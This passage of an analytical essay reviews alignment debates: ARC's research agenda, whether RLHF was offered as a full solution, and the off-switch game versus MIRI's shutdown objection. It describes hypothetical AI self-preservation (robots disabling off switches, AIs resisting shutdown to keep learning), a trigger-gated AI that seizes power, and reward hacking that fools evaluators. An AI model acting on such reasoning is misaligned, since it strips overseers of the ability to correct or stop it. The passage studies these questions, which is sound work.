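The third part, *Low Probability Estimation*, includes Christiano's example of an AI that behaves well until it sees the prime factors of a particular very large number, and then seizes power. Those factors are astronomically unlikely to appear in any set of test inputs that people can construct beforehand, so training the model to lower its estimated chance of catastrophe would barely affect the AI's plan. ARC's first experiment on low probability estimation had also gone badly, since its method did worse than an existing one.

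A change in how companies train AI systems could also defeat the plan. ARC intended to build its explanation during a model's training. Matolcsi asked what would happen if a company only added further training to a model it had made years earlier, and understood ARC to think this could make the plan fail.

### What survived the revision

ARC recommended the posts on its blog. A colleague there replied in a comment that they described the overall plan well, but that the research was best justified by a more modest goal, a formal theory of heuristic arguments that works on neural networks. Matolcsi answered that empirical regularities would be a problem for that goal too. Later in the same thread, after discussing it with others, the colleague agreed that no realistic use in alignment could avoid them, so the objection still applied to the smaller goal.

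In 2026 someone "back at ARC", evidently Christiano, replied point by point to Matolcsi's first post. The commenter wrote that Matolcsi had gone "a bit out on a limb" in describing capacity allocation, since ARC had no clear view in 2025. But Hilton's overview suggests that Matolcsi described the agenda of early 2025 accurately. Six months before Matolcsi's post, the overview had listed capacity allocation as an open problem in much the same terms. It had also listed empirical regularities, with the relative value of a queen and a pawn in chess as an example.

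By 2026 ARC no longer held that view of chess. It now aims to explain everything that happens inside a purely computational system, including how much losing the queen lowers a program's chance of winning. It takes only facts about data from the outside world as given. ARC also dropped the idea of a budget divided among questions, and now wants one explanation about as large as the network itself, with extra computing time to cover details that have no deeper structure.

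This answers much of Matolcsi's case about capacity allocation, though the problem reappears when ARC must decide which facts about the outside world to model. The reply acknowledged this, and also that the changes make the agenda look more ambitious. It defended leaving the outside world for later by arguing that if the method fails, it will probably fail on closed systems first. This order is reasonable, but it leaves Matolcsi's greatest worry unanswered for any model trained on real data.

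*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one ARC researcher's personal account of the new agenda, says that neither Hilton's overview nor Matolcsi's posts reflect much of what is now central. Anomaly detection has become optional and is mostly set aside, so Matolcsi's objections to it no longer threaten the main plan. ARC did not refute those objections, and the researcher could not "even begin to articulate" how anomaly detection would work. The main plan still ends by training a model against an estimated probability of catastrophe, so the example of the prime factors still applies.

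ARC has made progress on the earlier steps, with an algorithm that estimates the average output of simple networks with random weights more efficiently than sampling does. Trained networks are harder because the estimator needs information about their structure, and the same researcher wrote that ARC did not fully understand any non-trivial problem of that kind. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano, who returned as executive director that year, put the chance of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals in time at about 10%, whereas Matolcsi had put it at roughly zero.

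### When the argument changes and the conclusion stays

Besides revising plans, as ARC did, people have revised their reasons for thinking such plans are needed. Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, traced how the case for worrying about AI had changed since Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Ben Garfinkel and Richard Ngo examined the same shift at around that time. Bostrom argued that the danger came from misaligned AI, and he assumed a sudden jump in AI capabilities. He used this assumption to support the claims that a single system could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else and that people could not solve alignment by trial and error.

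Christiano and Katja Grace dropped the assumption that AI would improve in a sudden jump but kept the concern with alignment. They argued that misaligned systems could end up controlling the future even if AI improved gradually. Other people proposed risks unrelated to alignment.

The claim that progress would be gradual was no longer an objection to Christiano's version. But that version strengthened the objection that engineers would correct their mistakes as they went, because the sudden jump had been the reason they couldn't. New arguments can also rely on old assumptions. A commenter on Adamczewski's piece pointed out that the newer worry about arms races depends on people expecting sudden growth to reward whoever moves first.

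Keeping a conclusion while replacing its reasons can be a sign of motivated reasoning, but it also happens in ordinary learning. Victorian reformers built sewers because they thought foul air spread disease. Bacteriologists later found that germs in the water did much of the harm, and this new evidence strengthened the case for sewers.

One sign of motivated reasoning is that people's confidence stays the same when their reasons change. If someone put the risk of catastrophe at 20% because they expected a sudden jump, they should lower the figure when they give up the jump, then raise it only as far as the new argument justifies. They could end up back at exactly 20%, but that would need explaining. It also matters whether the same people changed their reasons. Adamczewski described how the prominent arguments changed, and the assumption that Christiano and Grace dropped was Bostrom's, so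 they were not rescuing an argument of their own. This looks more like disagreement among people who share a concern than like one group protecting a belief. To show motivated reasoning, a critic would need dated statements from particular people.

### Dated versions

John Wentworth publishes statements of this kind. He posted "The Plan", an account of his research strategy, in December 2021 and has followed it with yearly updates. A critic can name the version they are criticizing, and a later reader can compare it with the newest one and apply the survival test. This only partly solves the problem, because each version records only what its author believed on that date. In one update, Wentworth mentioned the proof that he later disowned in private.

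ARC's 2026 reply to Matolcsi is more useful in this respect. Directly below his critique, ARC quotes his sentences one by one and states which of the views he described it has given up. ARC replied about a year after the critique was posted, and a commenter, evidently Matolcsi, answered that he was "no longer in the loop enough" to discuss it.

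## Straw men, and whether RLHF was ever offered as a full solution

A critic can misdescribe an agenda even when its proponents have written it down clearly and not changed it since. The proponents then usually complain that the critic is attacking a straw man, a distorted or weaker version of their position. This dispute arises over reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) more than over most methods. Critics argue that RLHF cannot make a superhuman AI safe, and defenders answer that nobody ever said it could.

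### Three kinds of straw man

In a textbook straw man, the critic misstates what an opponent said. Scott Aikin and John Casey's *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014) gives the example of someone who suggests amending the way a philosophers' association runs job interviews and is told that abandoning the system would be undesirable. Van Laar's *I Suppose You Meant to Say* (2007) quotes a three-part test: the critic attributes a position to an opponent, the opponent actually holds a different one, and the critic attacks the attributed position as though the opponent held it. To apply the test, a reader needs a text by the opponent to compare with the critic's description. As Aikin and Casey write in *Straw man* (2017), one can detect a misrepresentation only by knowing the correct representation. The test is therefore hard to apply when an agenda has no canonical statement.

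Critics still need some freedom to rephrase claims, because proponents are often vague. Van Laar allows this as long as the critic makes clear that the wording is new, avoids wording the proponent will obviously reject, and is open about how far the new claim departs from the old one.

In *Two Forms of the Straw Man* (2006), Robert Talisse and Scott Aikin added a form of straw man in which the critic may report an opponent accurately but has picked a weak one. Later work calls this the weak man and extends it to picking the weakest of one opponent's arguments. For example, people who favour local food say that it needs less fertiliser, travels less far and supports nearby farms. A critic who shows that the fuel savings are tiny, and then calls the whole movement ludicrous, has dismissed all three arguments after refuting only one. The test is whether the critic's conclusion goes further than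 the person or argument refuted. How common the weak view is also matters, because criticising a movement for something most of its members believe is not a weak man. *What are the limits of the weak man* quotes the economist Bryan Caplan's scale, which sorts foolish positions by whether none, some, many or most adherents hold them.

The hollow man, at the other end of Caplan's scale, is a position the critic invents and attributes to a vague group, often with the words "some say". The test for it is to ask for a name and a quotation.

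Aikin and Casey don't think any of these moves is always a fallacy. A teacher may refute a bad argument first to get it out of the way. The move becomes a fallacy when the critic uses it to end a discussion early and to make the other side look incompetent.

### How RLHF works

RLHF is meant for tasks where people can recognise good work but can't easily write down what makes it good. One example is a backflip. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, taught one to a simulated robot with three processes that ran at the same time:

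- A person watched two clips of the robot, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one.
- A neural network called the reward model learned to score clips in a way that predicted these choices.
- A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the robot's policy, the rule that selects its actions, so that it earned higher scores.

The scores have a precise meaning. If the reward model gives two clips total scores of R₁ and R₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers clip 1 is

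exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

If the two clips have equal scores, the predicted chance that the person prefers clip 1 is 50%, and if clip 1 leads by 2 points, it is about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. The robot learned to do one backflip after another from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. On eight simpler robotics tasks, training on 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true score. For a language model, the person compares two written answers to the same request, and the policy is the language model itself.

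The reward model predicts what evaluators approve of, which is different from what is good. Suppose evaluators compare a sound report with one that reads better but contains a hidden error, and 70% prefer the flawed one. The formula then fits best when the flawed report scores higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points. More comparisons from the same evaluators only make that estimate more precise, and policy training teaches the model to write more reports like the flawed one.

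OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) described a simple early case of this. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to help people judge depth. It is much less obvious what to add when the evaluator is reading a long scientific paper.

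RLHF also depends on having time to correct mistakes. In December 2021 Christiano told the interviewer Daniel Filan that a good reward function is enough if each decision is low-stakes, because developers can keep retraining the system on whatever it gets wrong. Retraining doesn't help if a single decision can cause a catastrophe, and Christiano said he was setting such decisions aside as a separate problem.

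### What its originators proposed

The question of whether anyone offered RLHF as a full solution can mean at least four things: whether its originators proposed it as sufficient, whether laboratories presented it as alignment, whether companies relied on it, and how far anyone expected it to work. A defender can truthfully answer no to one of these questions while a critic is thinking of another.

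Researchers had trained machines on human ratings and rankings for years before 2017, when a team from OpenAI and DeepMind developed RLHF in its present form by making it work with large neural networks. Their 2017 paper described communicating our real objectives to AI systems as "a significant step" towards dealing with misalignment. DeepMind (2017) called removing hand-written goals "an important step", and OpenAI used similar words. These texts don't present RLHF as sufficient, but they also don't explain where the researchers expected it to fail in far more capable systems, so a reader in 2017 could not have told from them how large the remaining steps were.

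Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) gives a much fuller account. He wrote that since 2015 he had expected simple versions of the approach to run into difficulties and perhaps to be "totally unworkable". He expected this because people find it hard to evaluate the consequences of what an AI does, and because an AI might behave well until it had a chance to seize control, then act too fast for anyone to stop it. He meant RLHF as a first step towards methods such as iterated amplification and debate, and had hoped to have a prototype of amplification by the end of 2018.

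Christiano spent years building RLHF even though he expected it to fail eventually. He says that before 2017 most of the machine-learning researchers he talked to thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical for more mundane reasons, and so took no interest in its deeper problems. More elaborate methods also learn from expensive feedback, so nobody could build those either. He also thought that warnings about RLHF's eventual failures would persuade few people while nobody had implemented it or seen it fail.

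Christiano's account of his own intentions is probably accurate. He wrote it after RLHF had become controversial, and people remember their past plans as tidier than they were. But in the 2021 interview, before ChatGPT existed, he already treated a good reward function as one part of the problem.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) is more awkward for the defence. Jan Leike, who also co-wrote the 2017 paper, wrote it with colleagues at DeepMind about reward modelling, the same combination of a learned reward and a trained policy. Their stated aim was to solve all "design specification problems", a class that includes AI systems that resist being switched off, cheat when unsupervised or break out of containment, and they called the method a "one-stop solution" for this class. They wanted techniques that would keep working on systems with superhuman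 abilities, and proposed to get there by having AI systems trained in this way help people evaluate the next ones.

They supported this ambition by arguing briefly that if any behaviour avoids all these problems, then some reward function makes that behaviour optimal. This is true, but it doesn't show that people's feedback would lead a reward model to that function. For that, they relied on a stated assumption that a system can learn users' intentions accurately enough. They also assumed that for many tasks evaluating a result is easier than producing it.

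The paper also includes a disclaimer that success is not guaranteed and that readers should not take the research direction for "a plan that, when executed, achieves agent alignment". So a critic may fairly say that DeepMind researchers put forward an extended form of reward modelling as a candidate solution to the whole technical problem. A critic misstates the paper by claiming that they promised it would work or thought unaided human judgement would be enough, as does a defender who claims that nobody ever hoped this family of methods could solve the whole problem.

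### What laboratories called it

Laboratories did present RLHF as alignment. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues wrote that large language models that give untruthful, toxic or unhelpful answers "are not aligned with their users", and offered fine-tuning with human feedback as a way to align them. They called the resulting models InstructGPT. In August 2022, OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* named RLHF as the company's main technique for aligning its deployed language models.

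In the same document, OpenAI wrote that it did not expect RLHF "to be sufficient to align AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Its reason was that RLHF assumes people can accurately evaluate what a system does, and a more capable model might learn to tell its evaluators what they want to hear. OpenAI therefore planned to train AI systems to assist human evaluators, and eventually to do alignment research. In one early test, people given a model's written criticisms found 50% more flaws in summaries.

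"Alignment" has two meanings in these texts. In one, a model is aligned if it follows its user's instructions and avoids obvious harm, which people can check by reading its answers. In the other, a system is aligned if it tries to do what its overseers want, even when it is more capable than they are. OpenAI claimed progress on the first, though it wrote that its models were "quite far from fully aligned" even in that sense. It denied that RLHF would achieve the second, but a reader who saw only the word "aligned" could easily think the company had claimed progress on both.

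After August 2022, the claim that OpenAI considered RLHF enough for AGI fails van Laar's conditions, because the company had already publicly rejected that wording. A year later it set a goal of solving superintelligence alignment within four years, as Leike explained in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), and that goal would make little sense if the company thought it already had the solution. A critic could still object that calling RLHF an alignment technique made customers and the public overestimate what it did. OpenAI's disclaimer does not answer that objection, because far more people used the products than read the document.

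### What companies relied on

Companies relied heavily on RLHF. According to OpenAI, people preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of an ordinary language model a hundred times larger. The fine-tuning took about 20,000 hours of human feedback and less than 2% of the computing power used in the initial training of GPT-3, the model it was based on. Few safety methods improve a product so much for so little money. By 2023 RLHF was a key part of training both OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude.

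The successors took longer to show results. In the comments on his 2023 post, Christiano wrote that he had expected debate and related methods to start giving interesting results with models the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3. The models had to be roughly a hundred times larger. He called this a "big miscalculation", and thought the strongest argument against the value of his early work was that researchers could have waited for larger models and meanwhile studied methods that worked on small ones.

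His mistake matters to the straw man dispute because it left a gap between the plan and what companies did. Better ways of evaluating AI were supposed to follow soon after RLHF. Instead, companies had a first step that worked well commercially, while the later steps barely worked at all for several years. Someone looking at what companies used in 2022 would have seen mostly RLHF, whatever Christiano had intended in 2017.

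As of 2026, RLHF is one of several parts of frontier training. Human preferences still influence how models answer, what they refuse and what tone they take. But developers also do a lot of reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can grade, such as code that has to pass tests, and they use AI models for much of the judging that people once did. Automatic grading can replace human evaluators only where a reliable check exists, and AI judges can have blind spots of their own. Much of the 2017 problem therefore remains in other forms, although critics who describe current training as only RLHF are out of date.

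### How far people expected it to work

Christiano, OpenAI and their critics agreed that plain RLHF would fail at some level of capability, but they disagreed about what that level was and whether modest improvements could raise it enough.

Christiano was fairly hopeful about this. He wrote that almost all the arguments for failure apply only above human level, and that nobody knows how far above. He considered it an open empirical question whether a trained AI would learn to deceive its overseers even if developers took simple precautions. He thought the existing arguments made deception plausible but could not justify 90% confidence over 50%. In his view, better feedback from people and AI systems working together, along with training on deliberately difficult cases, had a good chance of aligning modestly superhuman AI, which might then help with the rest of the problem.

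OpenAI's plan had a similar structure, and the company acknowledged a weakness in it. The least capable model that could speed up alignment research might already be too dangerous to use if it was badly aligned. OpenAI would then get little help from its own systems.

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that if companies trained powerful AI mainly on human feedback and took no specific countermeasures, AI systems would probably take control from people. Her conclusion is conditional on companies not going beyond that baseline, so replying that no serious researcher proposes to stop at RLHF does not answer her argument. A proponent can answer it by naming a countermeasure that would work and giving reasons to expect companies to adopt it.

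The claim that "RLHF won't align a superintelligence" therefore contradicts none of the people discussed here. A critic who attributes the opposite view to "alignment researchers" without naming any is attacking a hollow man until somebody supplies a quotation. However, a critic who argues that improved RLHF will fail before AI can do useful alignment research is disputing something that both Christiano and OpenAI put in writing.

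### Criticising a proposal and criticising a practice

The critics' best reply to the charge of attacking a straw man is that they are criticising what companies use RLHF for and what those companies credit it with, not what its inventors intended. Suppose a chemist develops a drug to keep patients stable until surgery, and hospitals then start sending patients home with the drug and no surgery. The hospitals couldn't defend this by citing the chemist's original paper.

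Criticising a proposal requires quoting the people who made it, while criticising a practice requires showing how companies train their models, what else they do to make them safe, and what they tell the public. A company's conduct is not evidence that Christiano thought RLHF was sufficient, and a defender can't excuse that conduct by quoting him.

Defenders can also make a fair critic look careless. Aikin and Casey describe the "iron man", in which someone improves a weak position and presents the improved version as what its holder meant. In their example, a politician denied that Ronald Reagan had ever raised taxes. A blogger defended the politician by saying taxes had fallen overall during Reagan's presidency. This made the interviewer, who had correctly challenged the denial, seem confused. Much the same happens when someone objects to RLHF as a company uses it today and is told that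 the real proposal is RLHF combined with debate and several other methods that the company has not yet got to work.

Christiano agreed with critics that people should reject a vague association between progress on RLHF and progress on alignment, and that improving RLHF is not automatically worthwhile. He gave less weight to the worry that RLHF hides problems and gives companies a false sense of security. He argued that researchers can still train models without RLHF to study them, and that companies without it would patch the same faults with cruder tricks instead of looking for deeper solutions. His claim about companies is a reasonable guess, but he offered no direct evidence for it.

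Christiano took more seriously the objection that, if the whole approach of training AI on evaluations of its actions is impractical, RLHF is not a first step towards anything. He agreed that this would be "a pretty powerful argument" if true, because most of the benefits he claimed would disappear, but he didn't believe it. Calling RLHF a first step corrects critics who say its inventors thought it sufficient, but it doesn't answer those who think the later steps will fail too.

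Critics can also blame a method for the behaviour of a model that wasn't trained with it. In November 2022, a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous writer janus, "Mysteries of mode collapse", reported that OpenAI's text-davinci-002 kept giving nearly the same answer to questions that should have had many different answers, and blamed RLHF. OpenAI had not trained that model with RLHF. Janus added a correction and removed RLHF from the title, but stood by the observations of the model's behaviour. The post was not a straw man, because it did not misstate anyone's position.

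The mistake was easy to make, because outsiders could not tell from the model's answers how it had been trained and had to rely on what OpenAI disclosed. Commenters on Christiano's post explained that OpenAI had trained the model to imitate the answers that human reviewers rated highest. This method used human feedback but did not train the model against a reward model. One commenter said that many people would count this as a type of reinforcement learning, and another disagreed because imitation does not teach a model to aim for high-reward outcomes. The original title was wrong in the narrow sense of RLHF, which covers comparisons, a reward model and policy training.

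The next model, text-davinci-003, did use RLHF in the narrow sense, and it came up in an argument about RLHF's commercial effects. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought that RLHF was the main reason for ChatGPT's success, and that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as roughly $10 billion of extra investment. Christiano called the figure unreasonable. He had seen only modest differences between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. He thought it mattered much more that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly with users and made it easy for many more people to try, at a time when the public had not noticed how good language models had become.

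Some of this was a misunderstanding. Habryka explained that the $10 billion was a share of total AI investment, which he put at $200–500 billion a year. Christiano then said he could probably accept a 2–5% increase from ChatGPT, but they still disagreed about how much of that was due to RLHF. Habryka also recalled Christiano saying in earlier conversations that RLHF was unlikely to have such a large commercial effect. Christiano answered that his position "was and is" that somebody would have developed RLHF sooner or later. Habryka said he might be misremembering and suggested checking their old comments.

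## Whether the shutdown objection to assistance games addressed the real proposal

The dispute over assistance games is easier to check than the one over RLHF, because the proponents published a theorem and listed most of its assumptions. In 2022, Stuart Russell said that MIRI's argument about shutdown misunderstood the proposal. He and three colleagues had published a paper on shutdown about six years earlier, so readers can compare MIRI's argument with it.

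### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analysed a single decision. A robot wants to maximise a person's utility but does not know how much utility a particular action would bring. Call that unknown amount U. The robot can do one of three things:

- act at once, bypassing the person, which yields U;
- switch itself off, which yields 0;
- announce the action and wait, so that the person can either allow it, which yields U, or switch the robot off, which yields 0.

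Their Theorem 1 assumes that the person is rational, meaning that they allow the action exactly when U is at least 0. Waiting is then never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks that U could be positive and could be negative. The advantage of waiting over the next best option is

Δ = min{ P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0] }.

The first quantity is what the robot gains by waiting instead of switching itself off. The second is the expected loss it avoids by waiting instead of acting at once.

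Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4:

- acting at once yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2;
- switching off yields 0;
- waiting yields 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

So the robot waits. If it were 99% sure that the action was good, it would still wait, but it would have much less reason to, because waiting would yield 9.9 on average and acting would yield 9.7.

Waiting is valuable because the person's decision carries information about U. If the switch went off at random, the robot would learn nothing and would have no reason to prefer waiting. The theorem also assumes that the robot's goal is the person's actual utility, that its initial beliefs about U match the distribution U comes from, that the person knows U, and that asking them carries no penalty.

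Hadfield-Menell and colleagues relaxed one of these assumptions themselves by letting the person make mistakes, mostly when little was at stake. They found that a robot that is fairly sure of U and doubts the person's judgement will stop waiting. They thought this was sometimes right, and said that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, for example, should not offer the toddler an off switch. They also warned designers against making robots as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what its owner wants is useless.

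### A robot that disables the switch first

Now give the robot a fourth option. It can disable the switch, find out U in some other way at a cost of 1, and then act only if U is positive. In the example this yields 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5, which is less than 6, so the robot still waits for a rational person. But if the person gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, waiting yields

0.6 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 20 = 4.6,

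and the robot disables the switch. The calculation follows Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, who allowed the person to err with any probability, and with different probabilities for good and bad actions. With an error rate of e, waiting is worth 6 − 14e here, so the robot stops waiting once the person errs more than about one time in fourteen. If finding out U cost nothing, any error rate above zero would be enough.

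Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conceded this possibility in their conclusion. They described an important limitation of their model, which was that the person at the switch was the robot's only source of information about U. With other sources, they wrote, the robot might have reason to "disable its off switch, learn that information, and then decide". Proponents therefore cannot say that a critic who raises this case has misread the proposal, since it appears in the paper.

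The robot in this example helps the person by disabling the switch, because they can then expect 5 instead of 4.6. The robot becomes dangerous only if what it learns about U is wrong.

### Fully updated deference

MIRI's objection, set out in Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, concerns a robot of that kind. The page, a reference article describing the state of the field as of 2017, gives the example of an AI that considers three possible utility functions equally likely to be the right one. The AI starts optimising the first and sees its programmers heading for the shutdown button, so it concludes that the first is wrong and that the other two are equally likely. It could then pick one of them, compromise between them, or shut down and let people pursue their own goals. If no compromise scores well on both functions, shutting down can be best even when people are much less competent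 than the AI.

Up to this point, the page presents the case for deference fairly. It even includes a point that strengthens the case: a realistic AI would consider far more than three possibilities, so any compromise between them would be worse.

The page then adds a sixth option, in which the AI avoids being shut down, studies people until it knows which function is right, and then optimises that one. This beats shutting down, because the AI ends up knowing what people know and is better at using it. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown from the start.

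Blocking the sixth option by making the AI believe it can't learn from observation which function is right would conflict with the argument for deference. That argument assumes that people would behave differently depending on which function is right, and if they do, the AI can learn by watching them. If nothing could ever settle the question, the AI would eventually average over the remaining functions and behave as though it had a single fixed goal.

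None of this would matter if the AI's final goal were the right one. Arbital accepts that if someone could write down initial beliefs that reliably updated to true human values, they could tell the AI to improve itself as fast as it could. The objection therefore also depends on a premise the page states openly, that all the initial beliefs anyone knew how to formalise would probably lead to a goal very far from what people want. The page supports this mainly by reporting that critics had immediately shot down every formal proposal so far.

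MIRI also made shutdown a much greater loss for the AI. In the 2016 game, the robot loses one action when someone presses the switch, whereas in MIRI's version the AI loses everything it could have done afterwards. This is a fair extension of the game, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offered their model as a stand-in for more complicated situations, including the extreme case in which the robot represents all AI systems and the person represents the human race.

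### Carey's faulty robots

Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) turned the premise about wrong beliefs into a worked example. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is an earlier name for assistance games. MIRI funded Carey's research, which is a reason to check the example, and doing so takes only a little arithmetic.

A robot chooses between a safe path worth 1 and a risky path worth 2 − 52θ. The value of θ depends on what the person wants and is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky path is worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of robots, a programmer has made a sign error and the robot calculates 2 + 52θ instead. The result is either 2 or 54, both more than 1, so a faulty robot takes the risky path regardless of its estimate of θ or the person's recommendation. In 5% of all cases the robot is faulty and θ is 1, and the person loses 50. Averaged over all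 cases, these losses come to 2.5, which is more than the 2 that the person could gain at best.

Adding an off switch to the risky path doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it. A faulty robot expects at least 2 from carrying on and 0 from shutting down, so nothing it could learn about θ would make it stop. If the programmers hard-code obedience to the shutdown command, the person can order the safe path and then shut down any robot that goes the wrong way. Working robots then yield 1 and faulty ones 0, for an average of 0.9.

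Carey then looked for ways in which a faulty robot might escape the hard-coded command:

- If there is a route that avoids the switch, the faulty robot takes it.
- If the designers offer every robot a large reward for shutting down, the working robots shut down too, and the average falls to 0.
- If the designers pay a robot what it would have earned by carrying on, the result depends on trifles. The robot stays near the switch if avoiding it costs slightly more, but goes round it if there is something to gain, such as reusing the switch's hardware.

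Carey reported the 2016 theorem correctly, and wrote that it applies when the robot's prior and reward function contain no errors. Carey objected that people need an off switch mainly when there are such errors. Russell's group later treated this as a legitimate extension of the model. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), a CHAI paper that Russell co-wrote, cites a later version of Carey's work among those that relaxed the game's central assumptions. Judging by how Russell's group treated the work, Carey was not attacking a straw man.

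The example proves that one error can remove a robot's reason to obey, but Carey chose the 10% and the loss of 50, so it is little evidence of how often that would happen. Carey also reached a milder conclusion than MIRI did, writing that it seemed "quite feasible" to describe, within the same framework, a robot with a small, verified shutdown module and no incentive to remove it.

### What Russell and Yudkowsky disagreed about

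Scott Alexander illustrated MIRI's objection on Astral Codex Ten with a hypothetical AI whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It asks people what the colour is, is told red, then kills everyone and makes red paperclips. Alexander then published the comments Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky sent him.

Russell and Yudkowsky partly agreed about whether anyone can build such a system. Russell gave AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, as an example of a system that is not purely deep learning, and called it an old-fashioned search program. Yudkowsky replied "Fair enough" and narrowed his claim. He said engineers can give a program a clear goal in an artificial world that they fully understand, or a goal defined by its sensor readings. They could train it to control what a webcam shows, but they do not know how to give it a goal concerning the actual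 paperclips in front of the webcam.

Russell and Yudkowsky agreed more fully about whether learning human preferences is progress. Alexander had written that assistance games only move the problem up a level, because someone must now program the rules for inferring preferences. Russell compared this to answering a request for the square root of a trillion-digit number with a square-root algorithm and a proof that it works. He said that by Alexander's reasoning, computer science had never made any progress. Yudkowsky accepted that a rule for learning preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves, and an Arbital article had already made much the same point. Russell was right about this, but he was rebutting Alexander's view, not MIRI's. His comparison also assumes that someone has found the algorithm and proved it correct, which nobody has done for human values.

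Russell and Yudkowsky disagreed about shutdown. Russell described an AI that starts with weak beliefs about what people want and gradually narrows them down, acting cautiously and asking permission while it still has something to learn. Yudkowsky replied that the AI will stop exploring once further evidence isn't worth collecting, and that because it can foresee this, it will protect itself now. Russell answered by applying the theorem to the AI's plan to keep observing. He argued that the AI will announce the plan and let people refuse if observing might do harm, and that there is nothing to worry about if observing is guaranteed to be harmless.

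Russell's answer works only if the AI expects people to refuse for good reasons. In the example with the fourth option, a robot that expected the person to be mistaken one time in ten did not wait for an answer. Even a correct refusal looks like a mistake to an AI with a wrong model of human values. Russell also said the AI would announce any action unless it was already certain what the person would decide. This claim omits the theorem's assumption that the person is rational and the limitation he and his co-authors published in 2016.

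Russell's complaint of misunderstanding came from the paperclips. He said that MIRI's AI was completely certain of a terrible goal, which could happen only if its initial beliefs gave every better goal a probability of zero. The reason lies in Bayes' rule. After seeing evidence E, the probability of a utility function U is

P(U | E) ∝ P(E | U) × P(U),

so if P(U) starts at zero, it stays at zero whatever people do or say. Alexander's AI considers only goals involving office supplies, and it can never find out that people would prefer to stay alive. Russell was right that an AI like this breaks the proposal's assumptions.

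However, Arbital's argument does not need a probability of zero. The other factor, P(E | U), is the AI's model of how people with given values behave. If that model is wrong, the AI can become confident in the wrong values even if it initially gave the right ones some probability. Some facts about values may also never show up in behaviour. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, taught a program one person's taste in risotto from choices between recipes, and noted that such choices reveal the order of the person's preferences but not their exact strength. An AI needs to know their strength too when it weighs a likely small gain against an unlikely disaster.

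Russell and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how much a small error would matter. Russell said that if the AI's final goal were 0.1% off, people would still get at least 99.9% of the possible utility, which is probably far more than they could achieve unaided. The 99.9% figure is true by definition because he measured the error by its result. Alexander had claimed that a goal 0.1% different from the true one poses the same danger, and he seems to have meant a difference in the goal itself. A utility function that is nearly right but leaves out one thing people need could have terrible results if a powerful AI maximised it. Yudkowsky expected errors of this sort, and thought that any rule people now know how to state would produce an AI that destroys everything people value.

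Alexander identified the crux as whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody could correct. Neither man offered much evidence on this. Paul Christiano, who had discussed it with Russell, understood him to believe that cognitive science might keep pace with AI, so that designers would always have initial beliefs good enough for the systems of the day. MIRI made the opposite forecast about this research.

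Russell's charge of misunderstanding therefore applies to Alexander's paperclip story but not to MIRI's own text. MIRI described the argument for deference accurately, then denied that anyone could meet one of its conditions. It did not show that this denial was correct, and Russell did not explain how to meet the condition. Christiano thought the objection established only that designers who make an AI uncertain must still get value learning right.

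### Bypassing people without a bad prior

Later papers found that an AI may avoid the switch even when its initial beliefs are correct. Garber and colleagues dropped the assumption that the person knows everything the AI knows. In their example, someone wants to delete some files and an assistant has obtained code to do it. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is for the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

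| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, a rational person allows the code on version 2.0 and refuses it on version 1.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4 if the assistant runs old code without asking and waits only when it has new code. So even a perfectly rational person can be better off when an assistant that shares their goals exactly sometimes acts without asking.

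If the person knows everything the assistant knows, the assistant can always wait without loss. Otherwise, the obvious remedies of giving the person more information, or the assistant less, can make the assistant wait less often. These results count against any claim that uncertainty about preferences is enough to make an AI defer. They do not bear on MIRI's premise, because Garber and colleagues assumed that the assistant's beliefs were correct.

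*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) questioned the theorem's assumptions about how the AI reasons. Waiting for the person is a way of learning, and by a well-known theorem, free information never makes a decision-maker worse off in expectation. But that theorem covers only agents that maximise expected utility and are certain they will update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may refuse free information because it might be misled. Exact Bayesian updating is also computationally intractable, so a real AI should give some probability to updating incorrectly. Neth argued that any such probability makes refusing information the better choice in some situations.

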